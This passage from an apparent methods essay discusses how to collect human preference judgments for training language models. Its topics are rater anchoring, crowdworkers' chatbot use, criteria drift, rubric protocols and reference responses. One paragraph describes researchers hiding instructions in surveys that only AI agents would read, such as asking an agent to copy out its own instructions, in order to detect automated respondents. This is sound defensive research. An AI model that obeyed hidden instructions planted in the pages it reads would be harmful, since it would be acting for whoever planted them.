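Someone who has just read the post can easily fill in what a vague summary leaves out. Writing the interpretation first brought out ambiguities that labelers might otherwise have missed. Stiennon and colleagues say they found the step helpful, based on experience rather than a trial. The labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of a set of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%). But the labelers had also received training and regular feedback, so this figure doesn't show how much the written interpretations contributed to the agreement.

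The labelers wrote their interpretations after seeing the candidate summaries, so this procedure is not a rater-first protocol. It kept the post from influencing how they read the summaries, but the summaries could still influence their judgment. It does show that a large project can fit a short writing task into preference comparisons, since the published dataset contains almost 65,000 comparisons.

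### Why "I don't know" has to be an option

Some raters will have no view on a message. If the form requires one, they will make one up, and abandoning it later will look like a change of mind.

Suppose 100 raters answer a question, but only 60 have a view and the other 40 guess. After the reveal, 6 of the 60 and 20 of the 40 change their answer. The switch rate, the share of first judgments that raters change after the reveal, is 26%. If the 40 had been able to choose "I don't know", the switch rate would have been 6 out of 60, or 10%. The team would also have known that 40 raters formed their opinion only after reading the candidates.

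Raters need the option to say "I don't know" before they see model outputs, because they may stop using it afterwards. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants faced six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the color of a turtle in an animated film, and could always decline to answer. Some had access to advice from an AI model that nearly always got these questions wrong. In the first four experiments they had to request the advice, and in the fifth it appeared automatically.

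In the last three experiments, some participants also gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows the share of questions on which people withheld an answer, counting blanks and random typing as well as "I don't know".

| Experiment | Money at stake | Withheld without AI | Withheld with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | No | 36% | 6% |
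| Second | No | 44% | 3% |
| Third | No | 17% | 1% |
| Third | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| Fourth | No | 32% | 2% |
| Fourth | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| Fifth (automatic advice) | No | 35% | 1% |
| Fifth (automatic advice) | Yes | 39% | 7% |

The extra answers were mostly wrong. When no money was at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right, and people with it got 9.2%. The people with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some answers they would have got right alone. The advice also made people more confident. In the third experiment, average confidence without payment was 29.6 out of 100 for people without AI and 75.9 for people with it.

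Payment made people more careful with the advice but did little to reverse the drop in "I don't know" answers. In the third experiment, people with money at stake requested advice on 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.4 for those without. In the fourth, the figures were 4.5 and 5.3. Payment raised accuracy among people with AI in all three experiments, from 7–11% to 14–17%. It also made them withhold more answers in the last two experiments, which repeated the payment rule with every question, but still far fewer than people without AI.

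The fifth experiment resembles the model-first order, in which raters see model output whether or not they want it. The results suggest that raters who start with the candidates will rarely admit they have no view. But Marcoccia and colleagues did not ask anyone to answer before seeing the advice, so the experiments don't show whether writing "I don't know" first makes people more cautious afterwards. The effect might be smaller for opinions, or with a model that is usually right.

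People without AI withheld far fewer answers in the third experiment, the only one that asked for a confidence rating after every question, than in the others. The researchers suspected that the rating encouraged guessing, so they dropped it, and the share of withheld answers rose again. The cause is uncertain because this compares separate experiments, but it's easy to avoid the problem by asking for confidence only after a rater has written an answer, as the prompt above does.

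Raters may also choose "I don't know" to save effort. Asking them what they would want to find out makes this less tempting, and paying the same for either response avoids penalizing raters who honestly don't know.

### When a chatbot writes the first answer

The main risk of asking for a full written answer is that a rater will paste the user's message into a chatbot and submit the result. This is worse than having no first judgment, because the rater has then read a model's answer before the reveal. If the chatbot recommends gentle deflection and the candidates do too, the rater will seem to have reached that view independently. As more raters do this, the candidates will appear to match human opinion more closely.

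*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) made the first estimate of how often crowdworkers used chatbots to do their tasks. In June 2023, the researchers paid 44 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarize medical abstracts. They trained a classifier on summaries that people had written before ChatGPT existed and on summaries that ChatGPT had produced, then ran it on the 46 new ones. It attributed between 33% and 46% to a chatbot, depending on the confidence threshold. The researchers checked these results against records of typing and pasting. Workers had typed five of the summaries without pasting, and the classifier had labeled all five as human. The sample was very small, and the task was tedious for people but easy for chatbots, so the estimate may not hold for other tasks.

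A month later, a larger team (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) ran the same task with 168 workers on Prolific, a platform popular with academic researchers. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, they again estimated that about a third of the summaries came from chatbots.

In 2025, the share of participants suspected of using AI or other outside text varied widely between platforms. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, gave a five-minute survey about drones and privacy to about 50 people each on Prolific and Mechanical Turk. They flagged anyone who copied survey text and pasted in long passages from elsewhere, pasted at least once for every open-ended question, or admitted using AI. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related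 internet addresses, so some may have been working together. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports a similar figure for Prolific. Of 928 participants between May and July 2025, about 9% appeared from their typing records to have submitted text from a chatbot or another outside source, despite measures to deter them.

Other figures are harder to compare. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* found that 34% of participants reported using language models to help with open-ended questions. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, they used them for some of their survey work, so the figure is broader than a rate of use in a particular survey. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 from another.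 Prolific funded that study and created its detection tool.

These studies used different tasks and detection methods, so the fall from a third to under a tenth on Prolific doesn't show that the problem is shrinking. None of them examined raters employed to compare chatbot answers. But the difference between platforms suggests that a team's choice of raters matters a great deal.

Chatbot answers also distort what a team learns from the text. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected chatbot answers to a question about handling drone data had a median of 31 words and four themes, compared with 12 words and one theme for the other answers. They were also more alike, and only 11% of them asked for the data to be deleted, compared with 30% of the others. A team that took length and range as signs of careful thought would favor the suspected chatbot answers.

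Raters have less reason to use a chatbot when asked for a verdict than for a full answer, because typing a sentence is quicker than consulting a chatbot. But they may still use one. Marcoccia and colleagues asked questions that needed only a few words to answer, and participants who could get advice by pressing a button did so for most of the questions.

#### Safeguards that researchers have tested

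Veselovsky and colleagues tested several deterrents on 720 Prolific workers, again with medical abstracts. They directly asked some workers not to use a chatbot, showed some the abstract as an image so they couldn't copy its text, and blocked copying and pasting for others. Some workers got both a request and an obstacle. Xu and Malkin tested a request on Prolific and blocked pasting on Mechanical Turk. The table gives the estimated rate of chatbot use with and without each safeguard.

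| Safeguard | Trial | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | Veselovsky and colleagues | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Text as an image | Veselovsky and colleagues | 27.6% | 21.5% |
| Blocked copying and pasting | Veselovsky and colleagues | 27.6% | 24.1% |
| Direct request and image | Veselovsky and colleagues | 27.6% | 15.9% |
| Direct request and blocked pasting | Veselovsky and colleagues | 27.6% | 15.8% |
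| Request, on Prolific | Xu and Malkin | 8% | 0% |
| Blocked pasting, on Mechanical Turk | Xu and Malkin | 83.7% | At least 27.5% |

Combining a request with an obstacle nearly halved chatbot use in the larger trial. A vaguer request to summarize in their own words had no clear effect on workers' chatbot use. The fall from 8% to 0% on Prolific amounts to only four people, so it is weak evidence that the request worked.

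Stricter measures can make the remaining answers worse. Among summaries that appeared to be human-written, those from workers asked not to use a chatbot kept fewer of the abstract's important keywords. When Xu and Malkin blocked pasting, 29% of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open-ended question. Another 14% of the records had no typing data, which suggests that some people had disabled the survey's code. Pasting is also one of the best signs of chatbot use, and researchers lose that sign when they block it.

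Asking raters afterwards whether they used AI is easy but unreliable. Of the 31 workers whom Veselovsky and colleagues caught using AI with their strictest tests, only 11 admitted it. None of Xu and Malkin's Prolific participants admitted using AI, although the survey promised that the answer wouldn't affect their pay.

Researchers who run such studies know about the problem but have no settled way to handle it. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers. Forty-four of those 100 had noticed chatbot answers. Most of the 44 had expected them and taken precautions, usually warnings or attention checks. Afterwards, 57% excluded at least some of the suspect answers, while 14% kept some without special treatment.

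Software agents that fill in web forms by themselves are a newer problem, and the 2025 measurements provide little evidence about them. Xu and Malkin found no participants using such agents, which were not yet generally available. Some researchers now add hidden instructions that only software should read. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) gives the example of an instruction to mention a favorite ice cream flavor, and recommends keeping such text invisible to people because seeing it could change how they behave. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) describes a version that asks the agent to copy out its own instructions, which earlier work suggests is better at catching advanced agents. Neither instruction would catch a rater who photographs the screen and types out a chatbot's reply.

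For a rater-first protocol, asking raters directly not to use a chatbot and recording when they type and paste seems better than blocking. Raters should know about the recording, as Xu and Malkin's participants did. A pasted answer isn't proof of chatbot use, since some people write in a separate program, so the team should check the text before penalizing anyone. If a chatbot wrote the answer, the team should discard it as a first judgment. The team can still use the rater's final judgment, but should group it with those from the model-first order.

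## Asking for the key considerations first

Instead of a verdict or a full answer, a rater can list what a good answer should do and then check each candidate against the list. This middle option records reasons without the work of a full answer. For the question about the mother with dementia, the prompt could read:

> Before you see any answers, list what a good reply to this person should do. Put each point on its own line, and word it so that someone else could check it with a yes or a no. Put a star next to any point that a reply can't do without. Please write the list yourself, without a chatbot. If nothing comes to mind, choose "I don't know".

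A rater might write:

1. It doesn't advise saying anything false. ★
2. It suggests a way to comfort her.
3. It brings up what she would have wanted before she fell ill.

The prompt asks for yes-or-no wording because a point such as "honesty" would be hard for anyone else to check. The stars record what the rater considered essential before the reveal. Without them, a rater who likes a candidate could decide afterwards that the point it fails never mattered much.

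Listing the key considerations first probably also changes how raters judge the candidates, as going through a list of errors did for Hosking and colleagues' raters. That is partly the purpose, but raters may then give too little weight to anything they forgot to list.

### Three protocols from 2026

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, set the strictest rule about what the people writing the criteria may see. They built a test for AI judges from 1,147 pairs of answers, favoring pairs that are hard to judge, for instance because the worse answer is longer, neater or more confident. Nine expert annotators wrote the criteria, which researchers call a rubric, in these steps:

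1. Two annotators separately read the user's instruction, but not the answers, and turn it into two to ten yes-or-no criteria.
2. They include requirements that the instruction only implies. A walking tour for elderly people, for example, needs rest breaks and accessible routes.
3. They leave out any criterion that depends on the features of a particular answer.
4. A senior reviewer merges the two lists, keeping the points of consensus and removing subjective or inessential ones.
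5. The team checks the merged list for contradictions and overlaps, and spot-checks some lists against other model answers.

The last step uses some model output, but only after the annotators have written their criteria. The fourth step would work poorly for the dementia question. If only one of two raters thought of the mother's earlier wishes, the reviewer would delete that point, although it may be exactly what the team wanted to learn.

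The researchers measured how often AI judges picked the answer that people had preferred. Each judge worked without a list, with a list it wrote itself, and with the annotators' list.

| AI judge | No list | Judge's own list | Annotators' list |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

The choice of list also affected human evaluators. On a sample of 100 pairs, two evaluators picked the preferred answer 92% of the time with the annotators' lists and 61% of the time with lists by Google's Gemini. In one of the benchmark's examples, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but doesn't give an interest rate. The annotators' list required a reply to ask for the missing rate. The model's list required correct arithmetic at an assumed rate, so the AI judge preferred an answer that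 made up a rate of 3%.

Even a short list can help. With two of the annotators' criteria, chosen at random, Gemini 3 Flash was right 75.4% of the time, and with eight, 85.3%. With its own full list, it was right only 58.0% of the time.

None of this shows that people should write criteria before seeing answers, because the AI judges also wrote theirs from the instruction alone. The large gap reflects who wrote the criteria and how carefully the team checked them. Testing the effect of order would have required a second group of annotators who wrote their criteria after reading the answers.

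#### Noting the needs behind a query

A less formal version comes from Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*. They asked 16 experts to compare pairs of long research reports that AI systems had written in response to the same query. Their guidelines set out this reading procedure:

1. Read the query and note, in scratch space, what it asks for, including sub-questions, scope, audience and format.
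2. Read the first report in full, then the second, without comparing them.
3. Reread them side by side, comparing how well they match the query and how useful, complete and coherent they are.
4. Choose one report and give the main reason in one to three sentences.

The researchers wanted to stop experts from settling on a preference after skimming the first few paragraphs. But the reports appear on the same page as the query, and the experts don't have to submit their notes, so nobody can tell whether an expert wrote the notes first, or at all. The researchers flagged pairs that an expert finished in under three minutes, which would catch someone who barely read the reports but not someone who skipped the notes.

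Lv and colleagues had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs and measured how often they agreed. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. After correcting for chance, agreement was 0.43 out of a possible 1 overall, rising to 0.50 for law and falling to 0.35 for the arts. All the experts had the same instructions, so these figures don't show whether taking notes first made any difference.

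A team could easily fix the weak point in this procedure by having the software ask for the notes on a separate page and save them before showing the reports. The experts would do little extra work, and the team would have a first judgment for every pair.

#### Revealing the material in stages

Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, controlled the timing more tightly. They tested AI models on 615 questions from business-school cases. An AI judge marked the answers against checklists that another model wrote from the instructors' solutions. To check whether this marking was reasonable, the researchers had three people with experience grading business cases mark some of the answers.

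The researchers used staged unblinding, which means that graders see the material a piece at a time and record a judgment at each stage:

1. They decide whether the question and the instructor's solution are usable.
2. They write their own checklist, with at least three criteria.
3. They see the model's answer for the first time and mark which of their criteria it meets.
4. They see the automated checklist and rate it.
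5. They see the AI judge's score and reasoning, and rate those.
6. They compare the two checklists.
7. They compare the two scores and say which they prefer, or that the two are equivalent.

In this protocol, raters see the model's answer and the AI's opinion of it in separate steps. A labeling team that shows raters an AI-written critique or score could do the same, because it keeps the two influences apart.

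The researchers reported results for ten answers that all three people graded. The graders' checklists had 10.7 criteria on average, and two lists for the same question differed in length by an average of 3.6 criteria. The human and automated scores had a rank correlation of 0.54, where 1 would mean they put the answers in the same order. Human and automated scores were within ten percentage points of each other 40% of the time, compared with 46.7% for pairs of human scores. For one answer, the human scores ranged from 0% to 100%. If a team has only one rater per message, the result may depend heavily on which rater's list it uses.

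After seeing both scores, the graders preferred the automated one or called the two equivalent in 74% of comparisons. They may have recognized better marking or deferred to the automated score. This protocol can't distinguish these explanations because no grader saw the automated checklist before writing their own. It does preserve each grader's original score, which the usual order would have lost.

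The graders' lists were also not fully independent of the automated checklists, because the graders could read the instructor's solution throughout and the checklists came from that same solution. The two kinds of list would probably have been less similar if the graders had worked from the question alone.

| Protocol | What people have seen when they write | Does the team keep what they write? | Did the researchers test the order? |
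|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | The instruction | Yes | No |
| Lv and colleagues | The query, with both reports on the same page | No | No |
| Patel and colleagues | The case, the question and the instructor's solution | Yes | No |

### Criteria drift

A serious argument against all three protocols is that people often work out their criteria by judging answers. Some criteria concern mistakes that nobody would expect until a model makes them. A list written before seeing any answers will therefore be incomplete, and a rater who sticks to it may judge worse than one who started by reading the answers.

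In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) made this argument after watching nine professionals who build products with language models. They used a tool called EvalGen to set up automatic checks on a model's output. In the standard task, the model had to pick out up to three well-known people or other entities from each of 100 tweets and describe them. Participants chose or wrote criteria, marked some outputs as good or bad, and saw how well the tool's checks matched their marks. They had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud as they worked.

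Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they came across new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for example, had required every entity to be a proper noun. After seeing how often the outputs broke this rule, they wanted to accept outputs in which most entities were proper nouns. Another participant hadn't considered whether the model could list Nike when the tweet contained only "#Nike", and had to decide after seeing it happen. Shankar and colleagues call such changes criteria drift.

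Two participants marked outputs before choosing any criteria, and both found this useful. One of them discovered rules that weren't in the model's instructions. A participant who had started with the criteria later said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

The researchers doubt that more time would have solved the problem, because raters changed their criteria in response to the specific outputs they saw. They compare this to grading, where teachers often revise their marking scheme as they discover common errors. If the researchers are right, even careful raters can't write a complete list of criteria before seeing the outputs.

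This is good evidence that people's criteria change, but it doesn't show that looking first leads to better judgments. The study had no comparison group, and all nine participants glanced through the 100 outputs before writing any criteria. They also needed one set of criteria to cover all 100 outputs, so they had many more chances to be surprised than a rater comparing two candidates.

It is also unclear whether the changes were improvements. The original rule about proper nouns may have been too strict, or the participants may have lowered their standards to suit what the model could do. A rater on the dementia question could also lower their standards, and an observer couldn't tell this apart from learning. For example, the rater might write that a reply mustn't advise saying anything false, then read two smooth deflections and decide that being mostly honest is enough.

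One participant in the study twice marked an output as bad to be consistent with earlier marks, despite not believing that it was bad. Raters who have written down their key considerations may feel similar pressure to follow one they no longer agree with.

#### Criteria from before and after the reveal

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) collected criteria from people before they saw any model output. They recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, and ten lay users who had received help from a nutrition professional or a tutor. Each person worked through three requests in their field, such as one for advice on losing weight. They spent about 10 minutes writing criteria for each request, then about 15 minutes reading three models' answers and adding or revising criteria.

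Everyone kept finding things to add. The table shows the average number of criteria per dietitian for some of the topics that changed most.

| What the criteria were about | Written before seeing answers | Added or revised afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Being easy to understand | 0 | 4.2 |
| Visual formatting | 0 | 1.4 |
| Encouragement | 0 | 0.8 |
| Diet safety | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Medical professionals | 0.4 | 1.4 |
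| Asking follow-up questions | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Fitting advice to the person | 2.2 | 1.0 |

The dietitians started with professional knowledge and turned to presentation once they had answers to read. The right-hand column counts only additions and revisions, so the lower figures in the last two rows don't mean that they abandoned those criteria. However, the researchers suggest that the answers narrowed people's attention.

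The lay users often thought of presentation before seeing any answers. In nutrition, their first lists included an average of 1.8 criteria about formatting. The gaps in a first list therefore depend partly on who writes it, and a team could fill some of them by combining lists from different kinds of raters rather than by showing raters model output.

The additions mainly responded to faults in an answer or copied something an answer already did. After a model recommended diets that a dietitian considered potentially harmful, the dietitian added a rule against the paleo diet and carb cycling. Another answer began by telling the user that a product was a poor choice, and a dietitian then added that a reply should state "right away" whether a product is ideal. The criteria of experts, lay users and AI models became more alike at this stage because all three drew on the answers they had seen.

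Szymanski and colleagues ask whether such changes are criteria drift or overfitting, meaning that the criteria fit these particular answers too closely. The study can't settle the question because the researchers invited everyone to revise or add criteria, which probably encouraged additions, and nobody used the two sets of criteria to judge new answers. Still, the two sources suggest that an added criterion that catches a fault in an answer is less likely to come from that answer's influence on the rater than one that rewards something the answer happens to do.

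### What comparisons can add

Lists that draw on comparisons between answers can predict people's choices better. Lv and colleagues used their experts' choices to train a model that writes criteria for a new query. The training rewarded criteria that gave a higher score to the report the experts had preferred. They then tested several kinds of list on pairs they had not used in training.

| Source of the criteria | Experts' preferred report identified |
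|---|---|
| One general list for every query | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, without further training | 58.5% |
| The same model, trained on an AI judge's opinion of its criteria | 61.5% |
| The same model, trained on that opinion and the experts' choices | 65.7% |

The general list did no better than chance, which supports asking for a new list for each message. Adding the experts' choices to the training improved the result by about four percentage points, a sizable gain given that two experts agreed only 71.4% of the time.

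*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (October 2025) found that adding new criteria throughout a chatbot's training improved results by up to 8% over using a fixed list. The new criteria came from differences between the answers of the model in training and those of a reference model. An AI model wrote them, so the gain shows that such comparisons contain useful information, but not how human raters would respond to them.

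Criteria that better predict experts' choices don't necessarily reflect better judgment, though. Lv and colleagues' experts chose between two reports after reading both. If a fluent style had swayed them, criteria that rewarded fluency would have predicted their choices well. A list of considerations written before seeing the reports might predict the same choices less accurately because it left out fluency.

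In OpenAI's CoVal project (January 2026), roughly 1,000 participants ranked four completions, which are a model's alternative answers to the same message, before they rated or wrote criteria. In OpenAI's validation, the criteria predicted the preferred completion in a pair a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The criteria's concordance with the crowd's ranking was about 0.75.

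This order makes sense for finding out why people ranked the completions as they did, since they have a definite choice to explain. It is less suited to finding out what they wanted beforehand. Suppose all four completions recommend deflecting the mother's question. A participant who ranked the gentlest one first will probably write about gentleness and may never mention telling the truth, because honesty didn't separate the options. Others may make up reasons for a choice they made on instinct. Neither problem would show up in the validation figures, which measure how well the criteria match the rankings. To detect them, OpenAI would have needed a second group who wrote their criteria first.

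### Keeping the first list and marking later additions

A team doesn't have to choose between the two orders. It can save a first list, let raters change it after the reveal, and keep the changes separate:

1. The rater writes the list and stars the essential points. The software records the time and locks the list.
2. The rater sees the candidates and checks each one against the list.
3. The rater can add a point or reword an old one. The software keeps the original wording, marks the change as later, and asks which candidate prompted it and why.
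4. The rater makes a final judgment.

Suppose the rater from the start of this section now reads two candidates. Candidate A suggests inviting the mother to talk about her husband. Candidate B suggests telling her he isn't here just now and offering her tea.

| Point | When the rater wrote it | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Doesn't advise saying anything false ★ | Before the reveal | Yes | Yes |
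| 2. Suggests a way to comfort her | Before the reveal | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Brings up what she would have wanted | Before the reveal | No | No |
| 4. Doesn't advise a misleading half-truth ★ | After the reveal, because of B | Yes | No |
| 5. Invites her to talk about him | After the reveal, because of A | Yes | No |

The candidates tie on the first list, with two points each. B meets the first point only on a technicality, because the father isn't there. After reading B, the rater saw that the wording of that point didn't express what they meant, so they added the fourth point. This criteria drift was useful, and a rule against changing the list later would have prevented it.

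The fifth point deserves more suspicion because the rater hadn't thought of inviting the mother to talk about her husband until A suggested it. It may be a good idea, or it may be on the list only because A included it. The team can check whether this matters by leaving the point out. A still wins by three points to two, and B still fails a starred point. If A had led only because of the fifth point, the team would have had reason to treat the preference as weak evidence.

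The third point is useful even though it doesn't help the rater choose between the candidates. It shows that both left out something the rater cared about, which a vote for A wouldn't have shown.

The software shouldn't automatically pick a winner from these totals, because a rater may reasonably care more about one point than about two others. But the team should ask raters to explain a final choice that goes against the list. The AI judges in *RubricBench* made several mistakes that human raters might make too. One noticed that an answer failed an essential requirement and chose it anyway. Another found that both answers met every point, then broke the tie with a consideration that wasn't on the list. Under the compromise, a rater who does this would have to add the consideration to the list, and the team would see that it was added late.

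#### Which additions to trust

The rater's explanation of each change helps the team decide whether to accept it. Additions that catch a fault, like the fourth point, are the easiest to accept. Additions that reward something a candidate already does need more care. Changes that relax a point, such as turning "doesn't advise saying anything false" into "is mostly honest", are the most doubtful because they move the rater's standard toward what the model produced. Relaxing a point can still be right, as it may have been with the rule about proper nouns, so the team should keep both wordings and check whether the choice between them changes the result.

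When an added point decides many comparisons, the team could show the user's message to other raters who haven't seen the candidates and ask whether a good reply needs to meet that point. If most of them agree that a reply shouldn't recommend misleading half-truths, the point probably doesn't depend on having read B. But people easily accept plausible suggestions, as Schroeder and colleagues' annotators did with labels from a model. The team should therefore mix in a few reasonable-sounding points that have little to do with the message and see how often the raters accept those too.

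Marking additions doesn't prevent anchoring. The candidates may still influence a rater who adds nothing, and a rater may add a point to justify a choice they have already made. Raters might also learn to write vague first lists, since a point such as "is helpful" rarely needs changing. Asking for yes-or-no wording should make this harder. None of these studies compared the compromise with the simpler orders, so its effect on raters' final judgments is unknown.

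The advantage of this method is that people who disagree about anchoring can use the same data. Those persuaded by Shankar and colleagues can analyze the complete list, while those more worried about anchoring can analyze only the points raters listed before the reveal. If both analyses favor the same candidate, the disagreement doesn't affect that comparison.

When raters keep adding the same point to different messages, the team may want to include it in the prompt. This would save time, but every later rater would then see the team's idea before thinking about the message. The software should label such points as the team's own, so that nobody counts them as views raters reached independently.

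## Adding human-written responses to the comparison

A first judgment shows what a rater wanted, but it doesn't put that answer among the candidates. If both candidates deflect the mother's question, a rater who wrote "tell her the truth" still has to vote for a deflection. One remedy is to have a person write a response that takes the missing position. Call this response H:

> I'm so sorry. The first time she asks in the evening, I'd tell her gently that he died, and stay with her while she takes it in. If she asks again that night, you don't have to repeat it.

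A team may already have such responses if its raters write full answers before the reveal, though nobody should then judge their own. It can use a human-written response in three ways:

| Use | What the rater does | Can the rater vote for the truth? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabeled candidate | Chooses among A, B and H without knowing who wrote which | Yes | H's style may matter more than its advice |
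| Reference response | Chooses between A and B, with H beside them as the standard | No | The rater may favor whichever candidate resembles H |
| Edit | Chooses between A and B, then improves the winner | Only if the edit changes the advice | The edit starts from the model's text |

### Why votes between two deflections can't favor the truth

Reward models normally predict a rater's choice with the formula introduced earlier, known as the Bradley–Terry model, in which only the gap between two scores matters. To see what this means for a missing position, split each score r into a part s for the position an answer takes and a part q for everything else, such as warmth and clarity. Real reward models don't keep these parts separate, but the split makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Since A and B both recommend deflection:

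r(A) − r(B) = (s(deflection) + q(A)) − (s(deflection) + q(B)) = q(A) − q(B)

If all the model outputs deflect, the value of deflection cancels out of every comparison, and no comparison includes a response that tells the truth. Collecting more votes therefore doesn't help measure the value of deflecting or of telling the truth.

Suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer A to B. The best-fitting gap between the scores is ln(70/30), or 0.85. Both of these reward models fit the votes equally well:

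| Reward model | r(A) | r(B) | r(H) | Predicted share preferring A to B | Predicted share preferring H to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.85 | 0 | −2 | 70% | 5% |
| Y | 0.85 | 0 | 3 | 70% | 90% |

Model X would steer a chatbot away from the truth, and model Y would steer it toward the truth. If the team adds H as a candidate and 60 of 100 raters prefer it to A, the best-fitting gap between their scores is ln(60/40), or 0.41, so H should score about 1.25. Training on these votes would raise X's score for H and lower Y's. If H and A are equally well written, the 0.41 measures how much more raters value telling the truth than deflecting.

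In a real dataset, the candidates for some other message may differ on honesty, and a reward model can generalize from those. Zhang and colleagues tested whether ordinary candidates vary enough for this to work. They took messages from PRISM, which they describe as the most diverse public collection of preferences, and had an AI judge pick whichever answer better fitted a given value, such as respect for tradition. They then trained chatbots on the judge's choices.

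Chatbots fine-tuned on PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, expressed the chosen value more strongly than they had before fine-tuning only about half the time, close to chance. Chatbots fine-tuned on answers written to be more varied did so about 70% to 90% of the time. The same judge labeled both sets, so the difference came from the answers. But the judge, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, also scored the results, and the test doesn't show how well chatbots would learn from people's choices.

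### Editing the model's answer

Editing an answer is usually quicker than writing one from scratch, and Meta used editing when training its Llama 3 models. Annotators compared answers from two models and marked how strongly they preferred one, on four levels from "marginally better" to "significantly better". They could then improve the preferred answer by editing it themselves or by giving the model feedback and having it revise the text. Some messages therefore had three ranked answers, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last.

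An edit is still anchored, because the annotator starts from what the model wrote. Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017), in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*, point out that a translator's edit of a machine translation differs from it only where the machine was wrong. A rater who edits candidate A may make the opening warmer and cut a repetitive sentence without reconsidering whether to deflect. The edit and A would then share a position, so comparing them would not test that position, just as comparing A and B did not. If the model made the revision, the "human" edit may contain no sentences that a person wrote.

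Edits could be much more useful if the team gave a more specific instruction, such as to rewrite A so that it recommends telling the truth the first time, changing as little else as possible. The two versions would then differ mainly in their advice, so a vote between them would be easier to interpret than a vote between A and H. The tone, length and choice of topics would still come from the model. Other raters should also compare the two versions, because changing the advice may not improve the response.

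### Using a human response as a reference

A reference response helps raters judge candidates without becoming one of them. Most of the recent evidence concerns AI judges rather than people.

*HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) collected 438 instructions of 11 types, each with a human-written response. Sixteen people, who never saw the human responses, compared 1,752 pairs of model answers, with four judgments per pair. *HREF* then measured how often AI judges agreed with these people, with and without the human response in the judge's prompt. The table shows the results for the best judge, Llama 3.1 70B.

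| Type of task | Without human response | With human response |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a supplied text | 64.8% | 73.0% |
| Reasoning over numbers | 66.8% | 73.8% |
| Writing new text, such as a poem | 64.1% | 70.3% |
| Extracting information | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| Combining several documents | 63.5% | 66.0% |
| Classification | 66.0% | 68.1% |
| Rewriting | 73.4% | 75.4% |
| Summarization | 68.0% | 66.9% |
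| Brainstorming | 65.3% | 62.5% |
| Questions without a supplied text | 58.5% | 55.3% |
| Fact checking | 69.0% | 64.0% |
| All tasks | 66.2% | 67.9% |

The human response helped on seven types and hurt on four. The overall gain was small, but there wasn't much room for improvement, since the people agreed with each other only 67.0% of the time. All four AI judges agreed with people more often when they saw human responses than when they saw GPT-4 Turbo's. But the smallest judge did better with no response (58.7%) than with a human one (56.8%).

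The results for brainstorming matter most for questions like the one about the mother with dementia. An instruction such as "What should I look for when buying a car?" has many good answers, and a single response covers only some of them. This can't fully explain the results, though, because the human response helped with poems, which can also take many forms. Each type had about 40 instructions, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

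A reference answer helps an AI judge more when the prompt explains how to use it. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested 11 AI judges on five datasets of human preferences, mostly for tasks that have no answer key. With a basic prompt and no reference, the judges picked the answer that people preferred 72.3% of the time. A similar prompt that included a reference but gave little guidance on how to use it raised this to 74.0%. A prompt that explained how to check each answer against the reference reached 79.1%. Better wording explains part of the gain over the basic prompt, because the researchers' own prompt scored 73.7% without a reference.

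GPT-4o wrote the references in these tests, so the tests measure the value of a stronger model's answer rather than a person's. Weak judges gained the most. Llama 3 8B rose from 60.1% to 77.5%, while Llama 3.1 70B rose from 85.2% to 85.9%. On one deliberately tricky dataset, the researchers also tried references that people had edited, and these improved even the strongest judges.

References also helped in training. The researchers had small chatbots judge their own answers and learn from the results, and those that judged with references scored higher on two standard tests. The gain was large for coding and mathematics but less consistent for creative tasks.

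One prompt, which only told the judge to pick the answer more similar to the reference, scored 77.7%, almost as high as the best prompt, so rewarding resemblance may account for much of the benefit. This works well when the reference is right. On the dementia question, though, whoever wrote the reference would decide whether honesty matters more than comfort. Raters would favor the more candid of two deflections if H were the reference, but they might favor the less candid one if the reference were a soothing lie.

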